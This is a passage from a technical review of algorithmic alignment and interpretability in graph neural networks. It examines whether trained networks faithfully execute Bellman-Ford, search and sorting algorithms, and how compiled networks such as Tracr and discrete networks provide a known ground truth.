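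Xu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, linear algorithmic alignment, in which every module only has to learn a linear function. They offer it as a hypothesis and prove it for the task of finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. For shortest paths, they support it with experiments in which networks that used a minimum extrapolated better than networks that used a sum.

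Training data matters even when the function to be learned is linear. The proof that an MLP extrapolates linear functions requires training inputs in every direction from the origin. Ordinary distances and edge weights are never negative, so the proof does not strictly apply to a module that receives them. The right aggregator evidently does not guarantee that a network learns Bellman-Ford either, because networks with min aggregation extrapolated worse when their training graphs were very sparse or very dense, probably because they had learned some degenerate solution.

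### Dynamic programming, and algorithms that fit badly

Bellman-Ford is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller subproblems. In Bellman-Ford, each subproblem is to find the shortest route to a node that uses at most $k$ edges. The 2019 paper argued that graph networks align with dynamic programming in general, since they also compute each node's new state from the previous states of other nodes.

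Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, object that this claim rested on a single worked example, Bellman-Ford. They describe dynamic programming and graph networks with one template, which copies the inputs to where they are needed, combines them into messages, and aggregates the messages at each destination. In Bellman-Ford, combining means addition and aggregating means taking the minimum. Each node also sends its old distance to itself along an extra edge of weight 0. A graph network follows the same template with vectors of real numbers, and also passes each message through an MLP. However, *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the exact link between the two as not yet fully formalised.

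The template is useful in practice because it exposes mismatches. Each candidate distance in Floyd-Warshall involves three nodes, while an ordinary message involves only two. Dudzik and Veličković therefore built a network that also computes a message for every triple of nodes, and compared it with one limited to pairs. These are the test scores on larger inputs for the bigger version of each network:

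| Algorithm | Pairs only (%) | Pairs and triples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 59.6 | 68.5 |
| Maximum subarray | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Insertion sort | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Matrix chain order | 67.6 | 70.8 |
| Optimal search tree | 53.0 | 54.6 |

The average rose from 35.2 to 39.4 per cent. The gain on Floyd-Warshall was small even though the new messages match its update, so a better fit was not enough for the network to learn the algorithm. Triples also require much more computation than pairs, because a graph of 64 nodes has 4,096 ordered pairs but 262,144 ordered triples.

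Depth-first search fits badly for a different reason. It follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last node that still has an unvisited neighbour. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) contrasts this with breadth-first search, which can update many nodes in parallel. Depth-first search must visit one node at a time and keep a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. On the example graph, a search that prefers nodes in alphabetical order visits s, a, b and c. At c it gets stuck and has to go back through b and a to check for unvisited neighbours. A message-passing network updates all nodes at once, so it must learn to keep track of the active node and the way back.

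*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) reports that its networks had low accuracy on depth-first search, even on small graphs. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) gives a graph network an explicit stack for each node's information, which lets it recall states from many steps earlier that ordinary hidden vectors tended to lose.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove that standard message-passing networks cannot learn a wide range of algorithmic tasks, and they design more expressive networks for those tasks.

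### From sample complexity to internal states

The meaning of "algorithmic alignment" has changed since 2019. In work by He and colleagues, it means the ability of graph networks to emulate classical algorithms. The essay in The Gradient suggests that a system which produces the outputs of a computation has arguably "captured" it. The theorem bounds the number of examples needed to get the outputs right, so neither claim follows from it.

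An architecture can align with several algorithms for the same task. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, points out that any of these alignments gives a bound on the number of examples needed to learn the task. The bound holds whichever algorithm the network learns.

In the monster game, for example, the longest solutions require seven rounds of Bellman-Ford, yet graph networks with four rounds scored 94 per cent and those with seven scored 95 per cent. Xu and colleagues explain this with an algorithm that searches from both ends at once and joins the two searches at a midpoint. On the example graph, two rounds from s give distances of 0, 2, 3 and 8 to s, a, b and c. Two rounds from c give 8, 4, 3 and 0 for the same nodes. Adding the two distances at each node gives 8, 6, 6 and 8. The smallest sum is the correct distance of 6 from s to c, which ordinary Bellman-Ford finds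 only in the third round.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether the four-round networks used this algorithm. The seven-round networks had enough rounds to run either algorithm, so the architecture's alignment with Bellman-Ford is not enough to show that they ran it.

There is, however, a setting in which alignment does constrain the internal states. To prove their theorem, Xu and colleagues show that the output of every module stays close to the correct intermediate result. If $e_k$ is the limit on the error after module $k$, their argument gives roughly

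$$e_{k+1} \le (L_0 + L_1)\, e_k + \varepsilon$$

So if the functions $f_i$ are the steps of Bellman-Ford and all three assumptions hold, the network's intermediate values will approximate Bellman-Ford's on most inputs from the training distribution. The error bound depends on the constants. With $L_0 = L_1 = 1$, it is $\varepsilon$ after the first module, $3\varepsilon$ after the second and $1{,}023\varepsilon$ after the tenth, so the guarantee can become very weak over many steps.

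Ordinary, answer-only training violates the assumption about labels, because the modules learn together and only the final output has a label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate labels are not available in practice, and they leave the analysis of end-to-end training to future work. In their experiments, they trained networks end to end and found the predicted pattern in accuracy, but that pattern is not evidence about the modules' outputs.

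Hints bring training closer to the theorem's setting but don't fully match it. At step 2 of the example, the hint for node b is a distance of 3. The theorem would also require a label for each message before the minimum is taken, such as 5 for the message from s and 3 for the message from a. The hint constrains only the decoder's output, not the node's whole vector. A step-trained network also learns all its parts together and uses the same processor at every step.

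Later theory has strengthened guarantees on outputs more than those on internal states. Wittig and colleagues give conditions under which a network trained on small graphs stays within a chosen error on graphs of any size. Their framework treats an algorithm as a map from inputs to outputs, so two different procedures for shortest distances count as the same target. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines a network as computing a graph algorithm if it agrees with the algorithm on all inputs of a given size. It has a separate condition for internal states, which is that the results of local update steps can be read linearly from the network's internal vector.

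Some results cover more of the network's internals, but they depend on special training. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) gives a guarantee for Bellman-Ford when training includes an added penalty on the network's weights. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains the modules directly on an algorithm's local instructions and proves exact learning for infinitely wide networks.

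A network's architecture can match an algorithm even when its trained weights no longer do. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) call this the "algorithmic alignment gap" in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They start from weights that implement a known algorithm exactly and limit how far training can move them. They tried this on image texture classification, not on graphs, and claim only that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation.

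Researchers have to check after training whether a network trained in the usual way matches the algorithm. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) observes that comparatively little work has examined whether the intermediate computation follows the reference algorithm. Even a network that met all the assumptions of the 2019 theorem would need this check before anyone relied on interventions, because the theorem covers only states that arise from ordinary inputs.

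## Checking whether the trained network follows the steps

A network is accurate if its final answers are correct, and faithful if its internal computation agrees with the reference algorithm. It can be accurate without being faithful. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati measured the two separately for networks trained on breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford. They expect a faithful network to answer correctly on graphs of any size, to hold the algorithm's intermediate values in its vectors, and to contain a mechanism for each of the algorithm's operations, such as choosing the neighbour with the shortest total distance in Bellman-Ford.

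A network that gives wrong answers on large graphs must depart from the algorithm somewhere. But a network can reach correct answers without following the algorithm's steps, so researchers also compare its internal states with the recorded run of the algorithm.

### Hint accuracy along a rollout

The most direct check decodes the hints after every step of a rollout and compares them with the recorded ones.

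Saldyt and Kambhampati applied this check to graph attention networks, in which each node weights its neighbours' messages and averages them. They used the CLRS data and trained at least 128 networks to see how much results vary by chance. The networks predicted the hints well only in the early steps, even on breadth-first search, where nearly all the final answers were correct.

A network that relied on its own wrong hints would have trouble reaching the right answer. These networks may instead have used the vectors they carry over from step to step and largely ignored the hints.

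The results of training without hints fit this explanation. The table gives scores on graphs larger than those in training, including scores from two control experiments with altered hints.

| Algorithm and hints used in training | Average score (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, standard hints | 94.8 | 99.7 |
| Breadth-first search, one neighbour at a time | 92.9 | 95.6 |
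| Breadth-first search, no hints | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Bellman-Ford, standard hints | 86.6 | 92.2 |
| Bellman-Ford, no hints | 90.1 | 91.8 |
| Depth-first search, standard hints | 11.8 | 21.0 |
| Depth-first search, simplified hints | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| Depth-first search, no hints | 16.5 | 20.6 |

The averages are higher without hints for all three algorithms, but this does not prove that hints hurt performance. For breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, the averages with standard hints include runs with slightly different training settings, which lowered those averages. The best runs score about the same with and without hints, so hints evidently made little difference to how well these networks could perform.

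A network with low hint accuracy might still be following the algorithm's steps. As Saldyt and Kambhampati point out, it might keep track of the nodes it has reached in a form that the hint decoder cannot read. The predecessor hint makes this testable on breadth-first search, because after the last step the correct hint is identical to the correct answer. If the network's answer is right but that hint is wrong, its vectors contained enough information for the output decoder, and the hint decoder failed to extract it.

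A decoder trained on small graphs may also decode vectors from larger ones incorrectly. Fitting a new decoder to the later steps could show whether the information is still there, but not whether the network uses it. High hint accuracy isn't conclusive either, as the finite-distance trick shows.

### Why depth-first search scores so low

On graphs of the sizes used in training, the networks scored about 99 per cent on all three algorithms. On larger graphs, accuracy fell sharply only for depth-first search. Saldyt and Kambhampati used the two controls in the table to rule out simple explanations.

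One possible cause is that the record has many more steps for depth-first search. When the researchers rewrote the breadth-first search record to add one neighbour at a time, the average score stayed above 90 per cent.

Another possible cause is the complexity of the hints. The standard hints for depth-first search include the stack, visit times, current edge, predecessors and visited nodes. Keeping only the predecessors and visited nodes, which are also the hints for breadth-first search, left the score almost unchanged.

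Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the loss, works best for parallel algorithms. They state this in terms of NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in parallel in a number of steps that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Breadth-first search is in NC. Depth-first search is conjectured to be outside it, because each step seems to depend on the outcome of the previous one.

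They call the hypothesis preliminary and offer two other explanations. An exact algorithm has to handle individual numbers precisely, while trained networks tend to spread information over many entries of a vector. Exact solutions may also be hard to find among the many approximate ones.

The hypothesis has some independent support. *Parallel Algorithms Align With Neural Execution* (Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković, 2024) compares networks trained on parallel and sequential algorithms for searching, sorting and finding strongly connected components. The networks trained on the parallel versions needed much less training time and made much better predictions.

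The control for record length shows that a long record does not prevent a network from learning the task, but it doesn't show that the network learned a long sequential procedure. A network can learn breadth-first search without any hints, so it can also ignore a sequential record and find the answer in parallel. The hypothesis also explains accuracy better than faithfulness, because even on breadth-first search, the easiest of the three, the networks did not follow the recorded steps.

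### Decoding the answer early

A network that follows an algorithm step by step should not have the answer long before the algorithm does. To test this, an experimenter can apply the output decoder to the network's vectors after every step, rather than only at the end of a run as is normal.

In September 2026, Mylonas and Spyropoulos did this for insertion sort in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each to its place among those already sorted. In the sequence 2, 5, 7, 4, the first three items are in order, so the algorithm only has to move 4 past 7 and 5. A sequence of 16 items requires 15 insertions, and the benchmark records one step for each. The last insertion changes nothing only if the final item is the largest, which is true of one in 16 random sequences.

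The standard CLRS network was trained and then tested on 64 sequences of 16 items. The decoder already produced a correctly sorted sequence for 5 of them after step 2, 13 after step 3, 32 after step 4 and 52 after step 10. The reference algorithm finished at step 14 on 5 of the sequences and at step 15 on the other 59.

The network also predicted a representative hint poorly at all 15 steps. During training, the loss on the final answer fell quickly while the loss on the hints hardly moved. But the loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the number that Saldyt and Kambhampati used with the benchmark's default settings, so the curves don't show whether the hint loss would have fallen with longer training.

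These results are good evidence that the network doesn't faithfully run insertion sort, but they don't identify what it does instead. One simple possibility comes from the benchmark's version of this task, in which every item exchanges messages with every other. The network could count how many others are smaller than each item, which would give the item's final position after a single round of messages.

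The output decoder could also do part of the sorting, because it compares pairs of items and could use their values to find each item's predecessor. But the number of sorted sequences rose from 5 to 52 over eight steps, so the processor seems to contribute. If the decoder did all the sorting, the number would probably have been high from the start.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that they applied the decoder at steps where the network doesn't normally use it. An answer that the decoder can read at step 4 may have no effect on later steps. The network might compute the sorted order in one part of its vectors while running insertion sort in another, and take its final answer from the insertion sort. The low hint accuracy provides no evidence that the network also runs insertion sort. A direct test would be to remove the early answer from the vectors and see whether the final output changes.

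In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, by contrast, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) forced a network trained to execute Bellman-Ford to stop before the reference algorithm would have finished, and its accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that the network takes new nodes into account at the same steps as Bellman-Ford.

But any procedure that passes messages only along edges needs multiple steps to carry information from the source to distant nodes. On the example graph, nothing from s can reach c in fewer than two steps, whatever the network computes. Late answers are therefore weaker evidence for faithfulness than early answers are against it. The insertion-sort network doesn't have this limit, because all its items exchange messages from the first step.

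### Comparing attention with a compiled network

A graph attention network could select a neighbour as Bellman-Ford does by giving nearly all its attention weight to the one that offers the shortest route. To establish what the weights should look like, Saldyt and Kambhampati built networks that run the algorithms exactly. Their method, which they call neural compilation, translates a program into network weights without training.

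They first assign one variable of the algorithm to each entry of a node's vector. For Bellman-Ford, these are the node's distance, a bit for whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own identifying number. If s, a, b and c have the numbers 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the vector for node b after step 2 is

$$h_b = (3,\ 1,\ 0.25,\ 0.5)$$

which gives a distance of 3, marks b as reached and names a as its predecessor.

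A short program then specifies which neighbour a node should select and how to update the node's variables. For Bellman-Ford, the program applies the usual update, but each node considers only neighbours that the search has reached. The node records the selected neighbour's number as its predecessor. A node with no reached neighbours keeps its old state. The program for breadth-first search leaves out distances and selects the reached neighbour with the smallest number, which is how the benchmark resolves ties.

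The network makes this selection with the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If $c_u$ is the candidate distance through neighbour $u$, the weight on $u$ has the form

$$\alpha_u = \frac{e^{-k c_u}}{\sum_v e^{-k c_v}}$$

At step 2, b has candidate distances of 5 through s and 3 through a. If we ignore b's old distance, $k = 1$ gives a weight of 0.88 on a, so b would receive a mixture of the two. With $k = 10$, the weight on a differs from 1 by about two billionths. This is why the compiled network uses large constants.

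The encoders and decoders also need compiled weights. One decoder converts the predecessor entry back into a node by finding the node whose identifying number is closest to that entry. The smallest compiled network has vectors of four entries and about 500 weights. Saldyt and Kambhampati extended the same pattern to the usual benchmark size, with vectors of 128 entries and about five million weights.

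The trained networks' attention barely resembled the compiled pattern in the early steps and later moved away from it. Across many trained networks, neither attention accuracy nor hint accuracy was strongly related to the accuracy of the final answers, so a high test score is not a substitute for checking faithfulness.

A mismatch in attention can have harmless causes. Once b has its final distance of 3, it can keep its old value or select a again, because 2 + 1 is also 3. Both choices are correct, but they produce different attention weights. A network that stopped selecting neighbours once its distances were final would score lower on attention accuracy in the later steps without making any mistake.

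The standard graph attention network also has no natural place to add up distances. Edge weights influence how much attention a node gives to each neighbour, but they are not part of the values it receives. For the compiled version, Saldyt and Kambhampati added layers that carry edge weights into the node vectors. When they trained networks with these layers, the average score on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6 to 90.7 per cent, but the best run improved only from 92.2 to 92.7, so networks without the layers can do almost as well. Those networks may pass information about edge weights through the attention weights, or leave the addition to the decoder.

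The decoder for predecessors can do this work because it combines information from two nodes with information about the edge between them, and takes a maximum before its last layer. Suppose the processor stopped after step 2 on the example graph, with distances of 0, 2, 3 and 8. The decoder could still compare the path to c through a (2 + 7 = 9) with the path through b (3 + 3 = 6) and choose b as c's predecessor, in effect performing the third step of Bellman-Ford. Saldyt and Kambhampati report that a surprising amount of computation takes place in the decoders. An experimenter who looks only at the processor could therefore wrongly conclude that the network skips a step that the decoder carries out.

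The researchers' smallest networks provide evidence that doesn't depend on how one interprets the attention weights. These networks use vectors of only four entries, which leaves little room for unusual encodings, and the compiled version proves that the right weights exist. The researchers trained such networks from 1,024 random starting points. On Bellman-Ford, the best run reached 59.1 per cent with the standard architecture and 88.8 per cent with the architectural changes made for compilation.

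Further training could also move the weights of compiled networks away from the exact solution, and average scores fell to just over 80 per cent. The size of the drop depended heavily on the order of the training examples. Ordinary training can therefore fail to find an exact solution, and can even move away from one it starts with.

### Plotting the internal vectors

Mirjanić and colleagues had already studied the internal vectors of Bellman-Ford networks in 2023. They worked mainly with a simplified network whose only nonlinear operation was the maximum over incoming messages, which is enough to express Bellman-Ford. For each graph, they reduced the node vectors at every step to a single vector by taking the largest value of each entry across the nodes. They then plotted the sequence of vectors as a path using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of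 points varies most.

The vectors had 128 entries, but three directions accounted for 96.4 per cent of the variation between points, compared with 2.3 per cent if the variation had been spread evenly. This shows that the vectors have a simple structure, but many procedures could produce one. Taking the maximum over nodes also discards which node has which distance, so the plots can't show whether b has a distance of 3 after step 2.

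To connect the plots to the algorithm, Mirjanić and colleagues used changes to the input that leave Bellman-Ford's choices the same. One such change gives every node $u$ a number $h(u)$ and replaces each edge weight with

$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

On the example graph, let $h$ be 1 at node a and 0 elsewhere. The edge from s to a then has weight 1 instead of 2, and the edges from a to b and a to c have weights 2 and 8. The route s–a–b–c still has length 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the routes s–b–c and s–a–c still have lengths 8 and 9. Bellman-Ford therefore selects the same predecessors at every step.

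When the researchers plotted eight groups of graphs related in this way, each group formed a separate cluster. They take this to mean that the network places graphs with the same execution close together. However, the graphs in a group also have the same edges, so the clusters could reflect the graph's shape instead of the algorithm's steps.

They also altered the vectors during a run. The network was 93.6 per cent accurate without any alteration. Removing the direction along which the nearest cluster varied most reduced accuracy to 63.5 per cent. Adding noise along that direction reduced it to 88.6 per cent, and adding noise in a random direction reduced it to 93.2 per cent, though the difference between the two is smaller than the spread between runs. These tests show that the output depends on the direction, which a plot alone could not show, but they don't show which variable of the algorithm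 the direction represents.

The paths moved a long way in the first few steps and hardly at all from the fifth step on. Bellman-Ford's distance estimates also stop changing once it has found all the shortest distances. But the network's accuracy fell when it ran for longer than necessary, whereas extra steps of Bellman-Ford don't affect its result.

The network's errors also differ from Bellman-Ford's behaviour. Nearly all the predecessors that were wrong at the end had been right at an earlier step, and only about one per cent of nodes never had the right one. Bellman-Ford can briefly drop a correct predecessor when it finds a shorter route through another neighbour first, but it always finishes with a correct one. The network's errors typically occurred where two routes had similar lengths.

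Long distances caused errors too. When Mirjanić and colleagues tested the network on sparser graphs, where routes are longer, accuracy fell from 93 to 87 per cent. It recovered when they scaled down all the edge weights. Bellman-Ford chooses the same predecessors when every weight is scaled by the same factor, so this test clearly shows, without any need to interpret the vectors, that the network departs from the algorithm.

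They also compared the network's final predictions with those of three deliberately faulty versions of Bellman-Ford: one that compared single edge weights instead of whole distances, one that scaled the distances by a constant, and one that added a little noise to them. The network's predictions were closest to the correct algorithm's and furthest from the edge-weight version's, which makes that shortcut unlikely. The comparison uses only final answers, so it can't confirm that the network follows the algorithm's intermediate steps.

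### Making the hints the network's only memory

Hint accuracy would be much stronger evidence if a network could not carry any information other than the hints from one step to the next. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built such a network for insertion sort, adapting the design of earlier discrete neural reasoners. The network arranges the items in a chain, where each can exchange values only with its immediate neighbours. Every position holds a value and one of six roles, such as the left or right item in the current comparison.

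At each step, a learned gate decides whether a position takes its neighbour's value, and another part of the network predicts the new roles. The network then reduces each role to a four-bit code and discards the vectors used to compute it, so only the codes and values pass to the next step. If both are correct throughout a rollout, the network cannot be running a different sorting procedure across steps alongside insertion sort, although it may still compute an individual step in an unexpected way.

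After training on sequences of 16 items, the network predicted every role and value correctly in rollouts on sequences of 16, 64 and 128 items, and sorted every sequence. The researchers built much of their knowledge about the algorithm into the network's design. They chose the chain and the roles, and supplied the result of every comparison between neighbours, so the network never had to learn how to compare two numbers.

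Even this was not enough by itself, because when an item reaches its place, the algorithm has to start on the next one, which may be far away in the chain. The network therefore has an extra node that receives information from the whole chain and sends a summary back to every position. In the successful version, the researchers also trained this node directly to recognise when an insertion was complete.

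Without that additional training target, the share of correctly sorted sequences fell from 100 per cent to 0 at all three lengths, including the length used in training. The extra node still had access to all the necessary information, and the network still trained on the correct roles and values at every step.

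## Fixing the algorithm by proof, compilation or design

To grade an interpretability method, a researcher has to know, independently of the method, what the test network computes. Accurate hint predictions are not enough, because a method might return the reference algorithm for every network that predicts its hints well.

Interpretations that researchers worked out by hand are a weak substitute for this knowledge. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes them as laborious to produce and possibly unreliable. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) notes that a well-known account of "induction heads", parts of small transformers that help them learn from context, later needed changes even for very simple models. A new method scored against the old account would lose points wherever it corrected that account.

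Researchers have four better ways to get a known algorithm to test claims against. They can prove that training allows only one algorithm, compile a program directly into weights, design the network so that a person can check every step, or train the network on interventions.

### A proof that low loss leaves only Bellman-Ford

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* proves that a graph network with a low enough loss on a few small graphs must compute Bellman-Ford's distances on much larger ones too. The network has $L$ layers, each with its own weights, and combines messages by taking their minimum:

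$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f_{\text{up}}^{(\ell)}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}^{(\ell)}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)}, w_{uv}\big),\ h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

$f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small ReLU subnetworks with $m$ layers each. Every node counts as its own neighbour over an edge of weight 0, so its old distance is always among the candidates. The source starts at 0 and every other node starts at β, which is greater than the sum of all edge weights. In the four-node example graph, the weights add up to 18, so β could be 19.

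The idea is easiest to see in a version with a single layer and only five parameters, which the researchers analyse first:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r \cdot \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(p\, d_u + q\, w_{uv} + b\big) + c\Big)$$

Here σ is the ReLU function and $d_u$ is the neighbour's current distance. The formula performs one exact step of Bellman-Ford if $rp = rq = 1$ and $rb + c = 0$. Many settings satisfy these equations, such as $p = q = 2$, $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $b = c = 0$.

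Eight training graphs are enough to force the equations. Four have a single edge, each with a different weight $a$, which is also the far node's correct distance. The network's output as a function of $a$ must therefore be a straight line with slope 1 through the origin, which gives $rq = 1$ and $rb + c = 0$. The other four are two-edge paths that start from the state after Bellman-Ford's first step. The second edge has weight 0, so the last node's correct distance equals its neighbour's, which gives $rp = 1$. The proof uses more than the two points needed to determine a line because the minimum or a ReLU unit may put some of the points on a different linear piece.

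A larger network has many more weights and could fit a small training set in other ways. The researchers rule these out with a loss that charges for every parameter that is not zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero parameters})$$

The targets are the distances after $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford. Most of the training graphs are paths with $K+1$ edges, in which the weights of the first edge and one later edge vary and the other weights are 0. The training set also includes two very short paths and a graph with two parallel rows of nodes. In that graph, edges along a row have weight 0 and edges that cross to the next position in the other row have weight 1. The source is at the start of one row, so the end of that row is at distance 0 and the end of the other row is at distance 1.

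The proof then counts the non-zero parameters that a network needs:

- Each update subnetwork has to pass a value through its $m$ layers, which takes at least one non-zero weight per layer, or $mL$ in total.
- At least $K$ of the message subnetworks have to do the same, which takes another $mK$.
- Each of these $K$ subnetworks must read both the neighbour's distance and the edge weight, so it needs a second weight in its first layer. This adds $K$.

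A network with $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights can run $K$ steps exactly. For two layers, two steps and two-layer subnetworks, this is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 non-zero weights.

A network with fewer than ten non-zero parameters fails on one of two training graphs. If an update subnetwork gives a constant output, both ends of a single edge get the same final value, although their distances are 0 and 1. If fewer than two layers combine distances with edge weights, the far ends of the two rows get the same value. Either failure adds at least $1/M$ to the average error, where $M$ is the number of reachable nodes in the training set. The theorem requires η to be below $1/(20M)$ in this case, so ten non-zero parameters add less than $1/(2M)$ to the loss, which is less than the error they prevent. An eleventh would add η to the loss without reducing the error. A network whose loss is within ε of the minimum,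 with ε smaller than η, must therefore have exactly ten.

With so few weights, each step of the network reduces to an update on a single number per node:

$$\bar{h}_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(\bar{h}_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{uv}\big)$$

For two steps, the path graphs then force $\mu_1 \mu_2$ and $\nu_1$ to be close to 1 and $\nu_2$ to be close to $\mu_1$, which leaves only the scale $\mu_1$ free. If $\mu_1$ is 3, the network's values for s, a and b after the first layer are 0, 6 and 15, three times Bellman-Ford's distances. The second layer adds three times each edge weight and divides by 3, so node c gets min(6 + 21, 15 + 9) / 3 = 8, which is Bellman-Ford's distance after two steps.

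The theorem states that every output lies between $(1 - M\varepsilon)$ and $(1 + M\varepsilon)$ times the correct $K$-step distance on any graph whose edge weights sum to less than β. The proof in the preprint's appendix ends with $2M\varepsilon$ instead, which makes the bound weaker by a factor of two but doesn't change the argument.

The reduced update also predicts what happens under intervention, because it applies to whatever numbers a layer receives. With a scale of 3, an experimenter who wants b to have a distance of 1 after the first step should insert 3. Then c finishes at (3 + 9) / 3 = 4, as in Bellman-Ford. Inserting 1 would give 3.33, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network runs a different algorithm. An alignment map for this network therefore has to include the scale.

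The preprint and the published version of *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* differ on networks whose loss is within ε of the minimum. According to the preprint's abstract, such a network implements Bellman-Ford with an error of order ε. According to the abstract published at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, it computes the $K$-step distances with an error of order ε, and only a network that minimises the loss implements the algorithm. The published guarantee covers only the outputs, but an abstraction claim also needs the intermediate steps. The preprint's proof does cover those steps, since it bounds the value after each of the $K$ steps up to the scale factor.

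This network learns from the result of $K$ steps, without hints for each layer, so it is not step-trained. Some training paths start from the state after Bellman-Ford's first step, but their targets are still $K$ steps later. The loss does not specify a node's value after the first of two layers, but the small number of weights forces that value to be a multiple of the correct distance.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network. Gradient descent can't minimise a count of non-zero parameters directly, because the count jumps instead of changing smoothly. The researchers instead penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values, a common substitute. They trained two-layer networks with 64 hidden units on two steps of Bellman-Ford and tested them on 200 cycles, complete graphs and random graphs. The relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

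They also tested the networks on sparse random graphs, first for two steps and then for six, by applying the same network three times in a row:

| Nodes | Two steps, with penalty | Two steps, no penalty | Six steps, with penalty | Six steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0202 | 0.0022 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0242 | 0.0029 | 0.0881 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0183 | 0.0041 | 0.0951 |

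Repeating the network made the error three to five times larger without the penalty but hardly changed it with the penalty. The penalty helped less in a narrower network whose first layer passed on one number per node instead of eight. On 100-node graphs, that network's two-step error was 0.017 with the penalty and 0.030 without it.

Training error did not show which networks would do well on test data. A one-layer network trained on a single step had a training error of 0.002 both with and without the penalty, but its test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. The weights did differ. With the penalty, they approached the sparse solution from the proof, so a researcher can confirm what these networks compute by reading their weights.

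### Compiling a program into a transformer

Compiling a program into a network avoids the uncertainty of training. Saldyt and Kambhampati compile programs into graph networks, and Tracr compiles them into transformers. Tracr starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, for instance by tripling it. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position reads and averages their values.

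A RASP program can sort numbers with these operations. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller and moves the number to the position given by that count. For the sequence 5, 2, 7, the counts are 1, 0 and 2, so the result is 2, 5, 7.

As Lindner and colleagues describe it, Tracr turns a program into weights in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It works out every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
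3. It translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head. An MLP for categories works as a lookup table, and one for numbers approximates the function with straight segments.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after the pieces it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. No other variable uses these directions anywhere in the network.
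6. It combines the pieces into ordinary weight matrices.

The compiler records where every variable is stored and which component computes it, which provides a complete answer key. For example, Lindner and colleagues compiled a program that computes the fraction of earlier tokens that are an "x". The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one marks each "x", and one holds the fraction. One MLP computes the marks and one attention head averages them. The other two layers do nothing and exist only because the architecture requires them.

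Trained networks are rarely as tidy as compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero. Its variables also never share directions, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. An interpretability method could do well on compiled networks by treating every non-zero activation as important, then fail on a trained network, where nearly all activations are non-zero.

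Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The loss penalised differences from the original network in the final output and in the output of every layer. For the program that computes fractions, the stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without loss of performance.

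But the compressed sorting network no longer matched its program. Its accuracy was close to 100 per cent, while the similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The compiled network stores a number's target position as a category, with a separate dimension for each possible position. The compressed one seems to store it as a single number. The network learned this different encoding even though the loss had a target for every layer, much as hints give a target for every step. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth.

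They regard passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. Each variable in a compiled network has its own place, so failure there is hard to excuse, but success doesn't show that the method can handle a trained network.

### Designing a network whose states a person can check

Researchers can also restrict a network so much that they can check everything it has learned. The discrete insertion-sort network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos follows this approach, which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, developed for graph algorithms. Their network has three restrictions:

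- **Discrete states.** After each step, the network reduces every node's and edge's vector to one of a fixed set of states. This bottleneck discards everything else.
- **Hard attention.** Each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour in each attention head, so messages can't blur together as graphs grow.
- **Separate numbers.** Distances and edge weights never enter the vectors. They only affect which neighbour a node selects, for example by marking the edge with the smallest number.

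The algorithm still has to update its distances, so a separate module handles the arithmetic. The number $s_i$ at node $i$ changes according to

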